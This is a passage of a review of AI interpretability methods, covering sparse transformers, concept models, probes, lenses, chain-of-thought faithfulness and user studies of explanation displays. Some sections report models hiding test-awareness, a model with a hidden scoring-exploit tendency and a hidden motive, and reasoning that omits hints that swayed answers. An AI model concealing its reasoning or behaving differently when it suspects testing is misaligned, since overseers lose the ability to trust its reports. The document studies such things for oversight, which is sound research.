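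*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets. No method was consistently best at classification, and methods that searched for especially sparse models took much longer to train. The study included no black-box models, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model instead.

The objection is stronger for images and text, where a single pixel or token means little by itself. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. No known short list of rules can write an essay, so for language the practical choice is between different kinds of large network.

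A model with a simple formula can also be hard to understand. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* considers a linear regression with 10,000 features. Each coefficient has a clear meaning, but "add them all up" explains little unless the features form meaningful groups. The paper fully explains PREDICT, a heart-disease risk model used by about a third of primary care practices in New Zealand. It groups the model's 12 predictors into four clusters, such as demographics and treatments, and then explains how the clusters combine.

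### Why sparse wiring helps

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* also shows why even a small dense network is hard to divide into parts. The example has four inputs, two hidden layers of 16 neurons and one output, with

4 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 × 1 = 336 connections

Any subset of these connections might be a part with its own function, which gives 2^336 candidates, or about 10^101. The paper concludes that finding the meaningful ones is intractable.

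A search can be easy even when the number of candidates is huge. A shuffled pack of 100 numbered cards has about 10^158 possible orders, yet anyone can sort it in a few minutes, because comparing two cards shows which comes first. The more serious problem in dividing a dense network into parts is that its wiring provides no similar clue. Every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so nothing marks where one part ends and another begins.

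Suppose instead that each neuron receives input from only two others. Tracing back from the output, we find two connections in the last layer, at most four in the layer before it, and at most eight in the one before that. At most 14 connections can therefore affect the output, and they have at most 16,384 subsets. In a deeper network, the number of connections can keep doubling with each layer we trace back until they reach every neuron in a layer, so sparse wiring helps most over a few layers.

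### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* applies this idea to small language models trained on Python code. Training begins with a dense network. After every update, the software keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks during training, but a zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron has a few dozen connections instead of thousands, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

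To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 tasks that each require a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that kept the loss at 0.15 (a probability of about 86% for the right token). They froze all other units at their average activations and counted the remaining connections. On average, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

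One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 units and nine connections, and works as follows:

1. One neuron in the first MLP layer becomes active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the final token, where it determines which mark the model predicts.

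Freezing everything else hardly affects performance on the task, while removing the circuit severely damages it.

A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure on new inputs is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size.

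The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand. They chose ones that looked simple, and each took about a day to interpret. The four main parts of the quotation circuit have just 41 connections to the rest of the network, so someone might be able to find the circuit without knowing the task. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and parts that the description leaves out have another 1,217.

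At a fixed total size, sparser models were more interpretable but less capable. Making the network wider without adding nonzero weights improved both, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. The researchers also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still lists this as a challenge. The researchers consider sparse models unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Their scaling results provide little evidence about very deep networks because they varied the models' width but kept the number of layers constant.

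### Tests of sparse models in 2026

Small circuits in a sparse model can still be misleading. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three language tasks, but the advantage was less consistent on the third. Drori also invented a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to have learned this task, yet the search found circuits of about 30 units that were right more than 95% of the time. A sensible version with "he" and "she" needed about 10 units.

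Another test used sentences such as "When Rita was at the store, Leo urged", which should continue with "her". A circuit can choose the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name, where both methods work. When both names had the same gender, the full model still chose correctly 81% of the time, so it could not simply have been choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Many of the circuits did use that method, and they failed almost completely on those sentences.

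Drori blames the circuit search rather than sparse training. The search accepts any small set of units that performs the task, and freezing the others can give the remaining units new roles. Drori also set unused units to zero instead of to their averages, which produced smaller but possibly less faithful circuits. A sparse model's weights describe it exactly, but anyone who deploys it still needs a faithful way to choose which weights to show.

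Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing a task by studying one weight at a time. They removed a weight and had a language model write a rule for where the removal affected predictions. A rule passed only if restoring the weight just where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. The rule also had to cover no more than half of the text and remain reliable on new samples.

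In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights passed, compared with 9.6% in a second sparse model and 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. The rules were typically as simple as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". They describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. The method also can't express rules about meaning, so it may miss some weights with clear roles.

Another approach limits how many neurons are active instead of how many connections they have. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, with only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer active at a time. On a detection test like the one Tigges and colleagues used, descriptions of its neurons were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 or fewer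 neurons were enough to give the predicted word at least 95% of its original probability, and the median was 12. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to reach the same loss as the dense model.

### Language models built around named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first calculates scores for concepts that people have named and then bases its output only on those scores. The design was first used with images and tables, and *From Found to Designed* (2026) notes that language model researchers have only recently adopted it. According to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a strict bottleneck often reduces accuracy because it discards useful information that the named concepts don't cover. Many designs therefore add a second channel for information that doesn't correspond to a named concept.

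The largest test so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the startup Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they labelled training text with more than 33,000 concepts and placed a concept module between the transformer's last layer and its output. In outline, the score for a token is

score = (sum of the contributions of named concepts) + (contribution of the unnamed part)

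If "Texas" contributes 3 to the score for "Austin", "capital cities" contributes 2 and the unnamed part contributes 1, an interface can report that named concepts supplied exactly five sixths of the score. Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept to change the output.

The concept module makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. The model's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller experiments, the penalty for adding concepts stayed roughly fixed as training grew, and the team's measures of interpretability improved. This is good evidence against the claim that the penalty for interpretability must grow as models become more capable.

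However, the exact sum explains only the last step. The transformer before the concept module still has many layers of ordinary computation, and the sum doesn't show how they got from "Dallas" to "Texas". The sum stays the same length however many layers come before it, so adding layers leaves more of the process unexplained. Concept designs are therefore more useful for finding which ideas influenced an output than for finding how the model arrived at those ideas. A concept's name could also be inaccurate even when its contribution is exact.

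Developers can also add concepts to an existing model. *Concept Layers* (2025) inserts layers that project a language model's internal vectors onto named concepts, and reports that the altered model keeps its performance and mostly agrees with the original. If developers deploy the altered model, any disagreements with the original are changes in behaviour rather than errors in an explanation.

### Stand-ins and unfamiliar data

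Because sparse models take so much compute, OpenAI's researchers also tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the two models' activations to match through "bridges", which translate one model's activations into the other's before each attention and MLP layer. They also trained combinations of layers from both models to match the dense model's outputs.

The researchers then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end with a colon had a weaker effect. The bridges therefore capture something the dense model uses, but the experiments covered only two simple tasks in a four-layer model. The sparse model is also, once again, a stand-in for the dense one.

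A simplified model can match the original network on familiar data but differ from it on new data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer transformers to close sequences of brackets such as "([]{})". They then reduced the vectors that determine attention in the second layer to as few as four dimensions, keeping the directions in which the vectors varied most. The simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right.

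The simplification seemed to preserve coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but to lose finer distinctions that mattered for unfamiliar sequences. A different simplification, which made each token attend to only one other, handled deeper nesting slightly better than the original network, so someone who studied it would have overestimated the original's ability.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer models that completed computer code. The gap was largest when the models had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement with the original model to 75% on Java, the training language, and to as little as 61% on other languages. These models were small, and each experiment simplified only one component, so simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger differences.

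A later experiment in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) suggests one cause. A network learned one easy feature and one hard feature. When researchers kept only the two directions with the most variation, the simplified network still identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four directions to beat chance. A method that keeps the largest signals can therefore remove something the network relies on, even if the simplified version looks accurate on easy inputs.

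### Pruning and distillation

Developers often shrink networks so that they take less computation to run. Pruning removes weights or units that seem unimportant, while distillation trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one. Neither method is designed to make the network easier to understand. The dense network with 336 connections is far smaller than almost any distilled language model, but its wiring still doesn't show where to divide it.

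Compression can make a network's neurons harder to read. When Korznikov and colleagues distilled a sparse MLP layer into a smaller dense one, each dense neuron combined the roles of about 150 sparse neurons. This result doesn't show that ordinary training produces the same mixtures.

A compressed network can also misrepresent the original. Friedman and colleagues cite earlier work in which pruning image classifiers mainly reduced performance on a subset of images that people also tended to find difficult. An average accuracy score might not show this loss, and an explanation of the pruned network would be least reliable as an account of how the original handles those images.

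## Displays that track the internals without reproducing them

A developer can also leave the network unchanged and display a simplified correlate, a quantity that varies with something inside the network without reproducing the calculation. A car's fuel gauge similarly shows roughly how much petrol is left, but not how the engine burns it. Like a heatmap, a display of a correlate can stay the same size however many layers the network has, and the theorems on explanation length don't restrict it. But the display can be mislabelled or track something that has no effect on the network's answer, and users can't detect either fault from the display alone.

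### From probe to gauge

Most gauges start from a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. A developer who wanted to show whether a chatbot treats its user as a child would take these steps:

1. Collect conversations with children and with adults, and label them.
2. Run each conversation through the chatbot and save the residual stream at a chosen layer and token.
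3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups of vectors.
4. Choose a threshold above which the display shows "child".
5. Calculate the score for each new conversation and show it on a dial.

A common classifier for step 3 is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), with *s* = θ₁*x*₁ + θ₂*x*₂ + …

where the *x* values are the numbers in the saved vector and the θ values are the probe's weights. If the vector is (3, 1) and the weights are 1 and −1, *s* is 2 and the dial shows 88%. A probe for a large model does the same with thousands of terms. Raising the threshold in step 4 produces fewer false alarms but misses more children.

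Like Steerling-8B's sum of named concepts, the score leaves out how the earlier layers reached their result.

### A dashboard for a chatbot

In 2023, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed giving chatbots dashboards that show the system's internal model of the user and of itself. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a prototype for LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot with 13 billion parameters. The dashboard sits beside the conversation and shows the chatbot's running estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a percentage.

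The team found no suitable collection of real conversations with labelled users, so they had language models play the users in 13,900 invented ones. They added the unfinished sentence "I think the gender of this user is" and saved the residual stream at its last token as the activation for the gender probe. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on invented conversations held back from training. Accuracy generally increased in later layers, which suggests the probes were using something the network had computed and not just the words in the conversation.

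Nineteen people then used the dashboard while asking for help with an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns of conversation, its estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, the estimates were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. The invented users may have revealed their attributes more clearly than real people do. The team didn't ask participants for their socioeconomic status, so it is unknown how accurately the dashboard estimates that for real users.

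These percentages measure how often the gauge is right about the user, not how faithful it is to the model. A perfectly faithful gauge would reproduce all of the model's mistakes about its users. For example, one man's dashboard showed him as female, and the chatbot suggested dresses. The gauge was wrong about him but apparently right about how the chatbot was treating him. Chen and colleagues saw this several times.

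Users could also set an attribute by hand and have the chatbot answer again. When one participant set socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened a Maldives itinerary from ten days to eight. Nearly half the participants found biased responses. Participants strongly wanted to see the chatbot's estimates (average rating 6.11 out of 7), although five were uncomfortable that the chatbot was making them. Most participants had a background in science or technology, and the sample is too small to show how the general public would react.

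### Lenses

A probe needs labelled examples and covers only a property chosen in advance, whereas a lens translates the activations at a middle layer into a ranked list of words without needing labels. The simplest version, the logit lens, takes the residual stream partway through the network and applies the model's last step, which turns the final vector into a score for every token. This works fairly well in late layers. In earlier layers, the same concept can correspond to a different pattern of activations, and the logit lens often produces nonsense.

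The J-lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, corrects for this difference. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) defines a table of numbers for each layer *k*:

*J*_*k* = the average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_*k*

Here *h*_*k* is the residual stream at one token in layer *k*, and *h*_final is the stream after the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a slight change in the first would alter the second. The researchers averaged it over many tokens in 1,000 texts. The words on display are those with the highest values of

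softmax(*W* norm(*J*_*k* *h*_*k*))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling, *W* turns a vector into token scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Leaving out *J*_*k* gives the logit lens.

In effect, the lens replaces all the remaining layers with one table of averages. Suppose a slight change in an activation raises the score for "spider" by 3 in one text and by 1 in another. The J-lens uses the average, 2, for both. It therefore displays the words that an activation tends to make the model more likely to produce, now or later, across many contexts. It does not show what the remaining layers do with the activation in this conversation.

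When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows the word "spider" in the middle layers, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21 first, then 42 in later layers and 49 near the end. The order of the layers reveals the order of the steps, so depth helps the reader here. An older method, the tuned lens, trains a translator for each layer to predict the model's final output. It tends to show the answer early and hide the intermediate results.

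The J-lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also doesn't show how the model connects the words it lists, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight". In roughly the first third of the network, the readouts are mostly noise, and some later ones also make no sense. The few words that are strongly active at any time account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, though this small part can have a large effect on what the model reports.

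Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares what the lens picks out to the thoughts people can put into words. The comparison is about what the activations do, and the paper takes no position on subjective experience. Labelling the list "what the model is thinking" would encourage readers to assume more than the evidence supports.

### Descriptions in sentences

Natural language autoencoders produce sentences instead of single words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained them for three Claude models. Each pairs two copies of the model under study, one that describes an activation in up to about 500 tokens and one that rebuilds the activation from the description. Training rewards both for a close match, which the researchers report as

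1 − (average of |*h* − *h′*|²) ÷ (average of |*h* − *m*|²)

where *h* is the real activation, *h′* the rebuilt one and *m* the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect copy would score 1. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A good score doesn't guarantee that every sentence is true, as Šekrst and Geld's example of the word "sorry" showed. The style of the descriptions isn't evidence of their accuracy either. Before the main training, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, then taught the first network to imitate the resulting texts. The descriptions would therefore sound like accounts of thought even if they were inaccurate.

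Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the two networks had developed a private code, in which odd word choices carried information that human readers would miss. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which is evidence against such a code. During training, the descriptions also got better at revealing facts that the researchers already knew from the context, although on one test the improvement was only from 83% to 86%.

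Editing a description tests whether it has any connection to the model's behaviour. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two activations to the model's residual stream. The model then often ended the poem with "mouse" or "house", but the method worked only about half the time.

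A second experiment is more convincing because the edited words were not the expected answer. A system prompt indicated a reward for even numbers, and the model gave even numbers to a user who asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common and had a larger effect than adding a random vector.

Claims about the input text are the easiest to check, and many of them are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description named a source that did not appear in the passage. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. On average, removing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether a particular claim was true.

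Claims about the model's internal state are harder to verify. The researchers used the descriptions to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, including suspicions it never wrote down. They found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never stated its suspicion in any transcript. The rate generally fell when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic, as expected if the measure tracks suspicion. But on a test about blackmail, they found signs of suspicion in fewer transcripts using the descriptions than using the model's own words, apparently because they sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. They recommend using the rates for comparisons, not as estimates of how strongly the model suspects a test.

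The descriptions have already given researchers useful ideas about what to investigate. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

Reading every description is impractical, because a 1,000-token response could come with nearly 500,000 tokens of description for one layer. Another layer might also give different results. In a model with a hidden tendency to exploit a scoring system, descriptions from just before the middle of the network mentioned that system, but descriptions from two-thirds of the way through did not.

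### The model's own reasoning as a display

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Interfaces can show this text without access to activations, and it is the explanation users see most often. To test for omissions, researchers usually add a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

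Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Earlier tests had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its number of parameters did, so this kind of unfaithfulness is not simply a result of size.

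The type of hint also matters. The models acknowledged sycophancy hints, which invite agreement with a suggested answer, only 53.9% of the time. Automated judgements of what counts as acknowledgement are uncertain. In a comparison Young cites, three methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

Users may see even less if the interface hides the reasoning and shows only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the reasoning with the final answer in 10,506 cases from the same 12 models. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning acknowledged the hint but the answer didn't. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the model with the best score in Young's test, the figure was 92.5%. The comparison included every wrong answer that matched the hint, so in some cases the model might have made the same mistake without the hint.

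Looking for a mention of the hint is also a crude test of faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For example, a hint could lead a model to examine option B first and find an argument that determines its answer. Text that didn't mention the hint would omit what led the model to the argument but still describe the argument correctly. The paper also points out that a model may mention a hint in a final check even though the hint had no influence on its reasoning.

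*Thought Branches* (2025) uses a more informative method, restarting the model at different points in its reasoning and generating the rest many times. If the model chooses B in 30% of continuations after the fourth sentence and 80% after the fifth, most of the shift towards B happens at the fifth sentence. The method can distinguish a hint that causes one bad step from a hint that biases many steps slightly. Neither method can find an influence that the experimenters haven't thought to vary.

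### Telling a correlate from a cause

A probe can pick up information that a model contains but never uses, so a gauge needs the same kind of intervention test as an attribution graph. Chen and colleagues changed the displayed quantity by adding a multiple of a probe's direction *v* to the residual stream:

*x′* = *x* + *Nv*

For each attribute, the researchers wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style hair for a formal event. They pushed the chatbot's estimate of the user in opposite directions and had GPT-4 judge which answer fitted which kind of user, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

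They tested reading probes, which came from the added sentence about the user, and control probes, which came from the end of the user's own message, where the chatbot prepares its reply.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading probe: accuracy | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Reading probe: successful changes | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Control probe: accuracy | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
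| Control probe: successful changes | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The reading probes detected the attributes more accurately, but the control probes were better at changing the answers. A probe's high accuracy therefore doesn't show that it has found the quantity that most affects the output. If a dashboard uses reading probes for its dials and control probes for its controls, moving a control changes something slightly different from what the dial measures.

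With the J-lens, researchers can run a more specific test by exchanging one word's direction for another's and leaving the rest of the activation alone. Exchanging "spider" for "ant" changed the answer about legs from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such exchanges produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% in Claude Haiku 4.5. Exchanging the intermediate words took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate word to work out the answer. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the direction for "spider" already contains some of the direction for "8".

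The same internal quantity can cause a model's output in one task and only correlate with it in another. The researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens in both tasks, so the display alone could not have shown that only one of them depended on that direction.

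A display can also omit information that the model uses. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them in about the right places, which requires some record of their length. But no numbers appeared in the lens until the researchers asked about the count. An empty display is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using some information, and a designer has to repeat the causal test for each kind of question the display is meant to explain.

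### Whether internal readouts beat watching the outputs

Even a causal quantity may add little to what a user could learn by watching the model's answers. In the benchmark *Pando* (April 2026), Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues measured how much it adds. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules that depended on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models also learned to give a true explanation of their rule, some a false one, and the rest none.

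A stronger language model saw ten of a small model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability method, and wrote down what it took to be the rule. Another model applied this rule to 90 new cases. These are the percentages of decisions predicted correctly:

| Information available | No explanation trained | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
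| Plus the model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Plus gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plus logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Plus circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

A truthful explanation from the model was more useful than any internal method. When the explanation was missing or false, gradients and relevance patching (a refinement of gradients) added about 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing (the method behind attribution graphs) gave no reliable benefit. An AI agent then spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve on these results and gained another point or two.

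Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any readout can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I* / 2)

where *I* is the information (in natural units) that the readout adds about the model's decisions, beyond what the observer already has. If the readout adds 0.02 units, the best possible observer gains at most 10 percentage points. A readout can therefore be accurate and detailed but still useless for prediction, if its details concern something other than the decision. This seems to be what happened to the weaker methods. Their scores mostly reflected which facts were in the input, while gradient scores also reflected whether the rule used them.

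The benchmark did not test the J-lens, natural language autoencoders or probes trained for the task. Its models have 2 billion parameters and learned their rules through artificial extra training. The sparse autoencoders came from a general collection for the original model, so they may have had no features for the new rules.

Predicting a model's individual decisions is also different from discovering that something is wrong with it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI auditors a model with a hidden motive, natural language autoencoders helped the auditors identify the motive even without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help with this task either.

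### False alarms when the property is rare

As with the detection test for neuron descriptions, a gauge that works well in tests can produce mostly false alarms if the property it detects is rare. Suppose a safety team applies a probe to 10,000 conversations, 100 of which have the property. The probe is right 95% of the time, both when the property is present and when it is absent. It finds 95 of the 100 real cases, but it also flags 5% of the other 9,900, or 495 false alarms. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are real.

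The percentage on a dial can mislead in the same way. Suppose a developer trains a probe on equal numbers of examples with and without a property, and its scores are well calibrated on that data. A reading of 88% then means that about 88% of the training examples with that score have the property. If only 1% of conversations in use have the property, and the two classes otherwise look the same as before, the same reading means a probability of about 7%.

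A higher threshold can reduce false alarms. If it lowered the false alarm rate to 0.5% but still caught 80% of real cases, the team would get 80 true alarms and about 50 false ones. Checking many tokens in each conversation produces more of them. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of tokens would flag about 39% of harmless conversations if it checked 50 tokens in each and the errors were independent.

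Small tests leave these rates very uncertain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of suspected testing in 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations. That is 4%, but with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%, or about 50 to 1,400 flags in 10,000 conversations.

### What the display should say about itself

A user can't see any of this from a dial, so the display needs a label that gives its scope, error rate and test conditions. The scope includes the layer and tokens covered, and the model version, because a probe's weights apply to one model's activations. The label should also make clear that a low reading doesn't rule the property out. A single accuracy figure is not enough for an alarm, which needs separate rates for missed cases and false alarms at the threshold in use, and the share of alarms likely to be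 real. Where the error rate differs between groups of users, the label should give the rate for each group.

The test conditions can change the figures substantially. The chatbot dashboard was much less accurate for real people than for invented ones, so a label that gave only its accuracy on invented conversations would be true but misleading. For the gender dial, a short label could read:

"This dial estimates whether the chatbot is treating you as male or female. It can correctly show how the chatbot is treating you even if the chatbot has your gender wrong. In a test with 19 people, the dashboard's estimates of age, gender and education matched what users said about themselves 78% of the time after six turns, and were less accurate for women. Changing the quantity behind this dial altered the chatbot's answers as predicted on 24 of 30 test questions."

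## What people understand from an explanation display

An accurate, honestly labeled display can still leave its reader with a false belief. Researchers can test for this by giving people tasks that require understanding the model. The results are mostly disappointing, even for models far simpler than a very deep network.

### Predicting what a model will do

People who understand a model should be able to predict its output on new inputs. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) gave this test to 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students made over 2,100 predictions of the outputs of neural networks that classified either film reviews as positive or negative, or people as earning more than $50,000 a year or not, based on their records.

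In one test, students studied 16 examples of a network's predictions and then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new inputs again. In the other test, they predicted how the network would respond to an edited version of an input they had already seen. The researchers balanced cases the network got right with cases it got wrong, so students couldn't succeed just by giving the correct answer.

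Before seeing any explanations, students predicted 62.7% of the outputs correctly for reviews and 70.7% for income. The table shows the change in percentage points after they saw explanations. The last two columns regroup the same responses by type of test.

| Explanation | Reviews | Income | New inputs | Edited inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (a weighted sum that imitates the model near one input) | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
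| Anchor (a rule that usually holds near one input) | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype (the most similar known case) | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary (edits that would reverse the output) | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of the 20 changes, only LIME's 11.3 points on income and the prototype method's 9.5 points on edited inputs were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant by chance even if no method worked. But the margins of error were between 8 and 13 points, so most of the other results are inconclusive. LIME's true effect on reviews, for example, could be anywhere from −8.6 to +10.6 points.

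The students also rated the explanations, but their ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped them with edited inputs. They rated the combined display among the best, although it did not clearly improve their predictions.

### Noticing a model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch a model's errors more easily when they can see the whole model. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression that used either two features or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. The two-feature and eight-feature models made the same predictions for almost every apartment.

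In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. They did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. Following the model would have improved their estimates, because it was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its estimate was much too high. Participants who could see this weight corrected the estimate less than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth, had the same result.

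The likely cause is information overload. In the fourth experiment, a short text noting that an apartment was unusual almost eliminated the difference. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who could see its weights corrected its errors better than in the first two experiments. An interface can therefore help people catch mistakes by flagging unusual inputs or asking users for their own judgement first, without any change to the explanation.

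Participants who saw all eight weights were worse at predicting the model's outputs than the other groups, even though their display was completely faithful and the model had no hidden layers. They were members of the public making quick estimates, and an analyst with a calculator could have reproduced every prediction. Still, even eight numbers can be too many for someone reading quickly, so simplifying the network may not solve the problem.

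### Confidence before and after a test

People tend to think they understand how things work until they have to explain them, a bias psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for this bias in people using SHAP scores. Their interface showed 16 loan applications in a spreadsheet, each with a predicted risk of default. Values that had raised the prediction were in red cells, and values that had lowered it were in blue cells. Users could load more applications or invent one and see the model's prediction.

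In an online study, 107 people rated their understanding of the model on a scale from 1 to 7 at five points:

| Stage | Average rating |
|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP scores | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 |
| After predicting eight outputs | 4.63 |
| After seeing how many they got right | 3.64 |

On average they got 2.66 of the eight predictions right, compared with 1.86 for guessing. After learning this, they rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any SHAP scores. In a supervised study with 40 people, who spent longer on each task, writing an explanation alone lowered the average rating from 4.60 to 3.95.

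Every participant took the test with SHAP scores, so the study can't show whether the scores helped. The model was also a random forest with seven features rather than a neural network. But the illusion is likely to matter for neural networks too, since Chromik and colleagues attribute it partly to the scores, which don't show how features combine. A user may see a pattern in a few applications and wrongly assume it holds for all of them.

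Together with the ratings Hase and Bansal collected, this is good evidence that a satisfaction survey can't show whether a display works, so a designer has to test what people can do with it.

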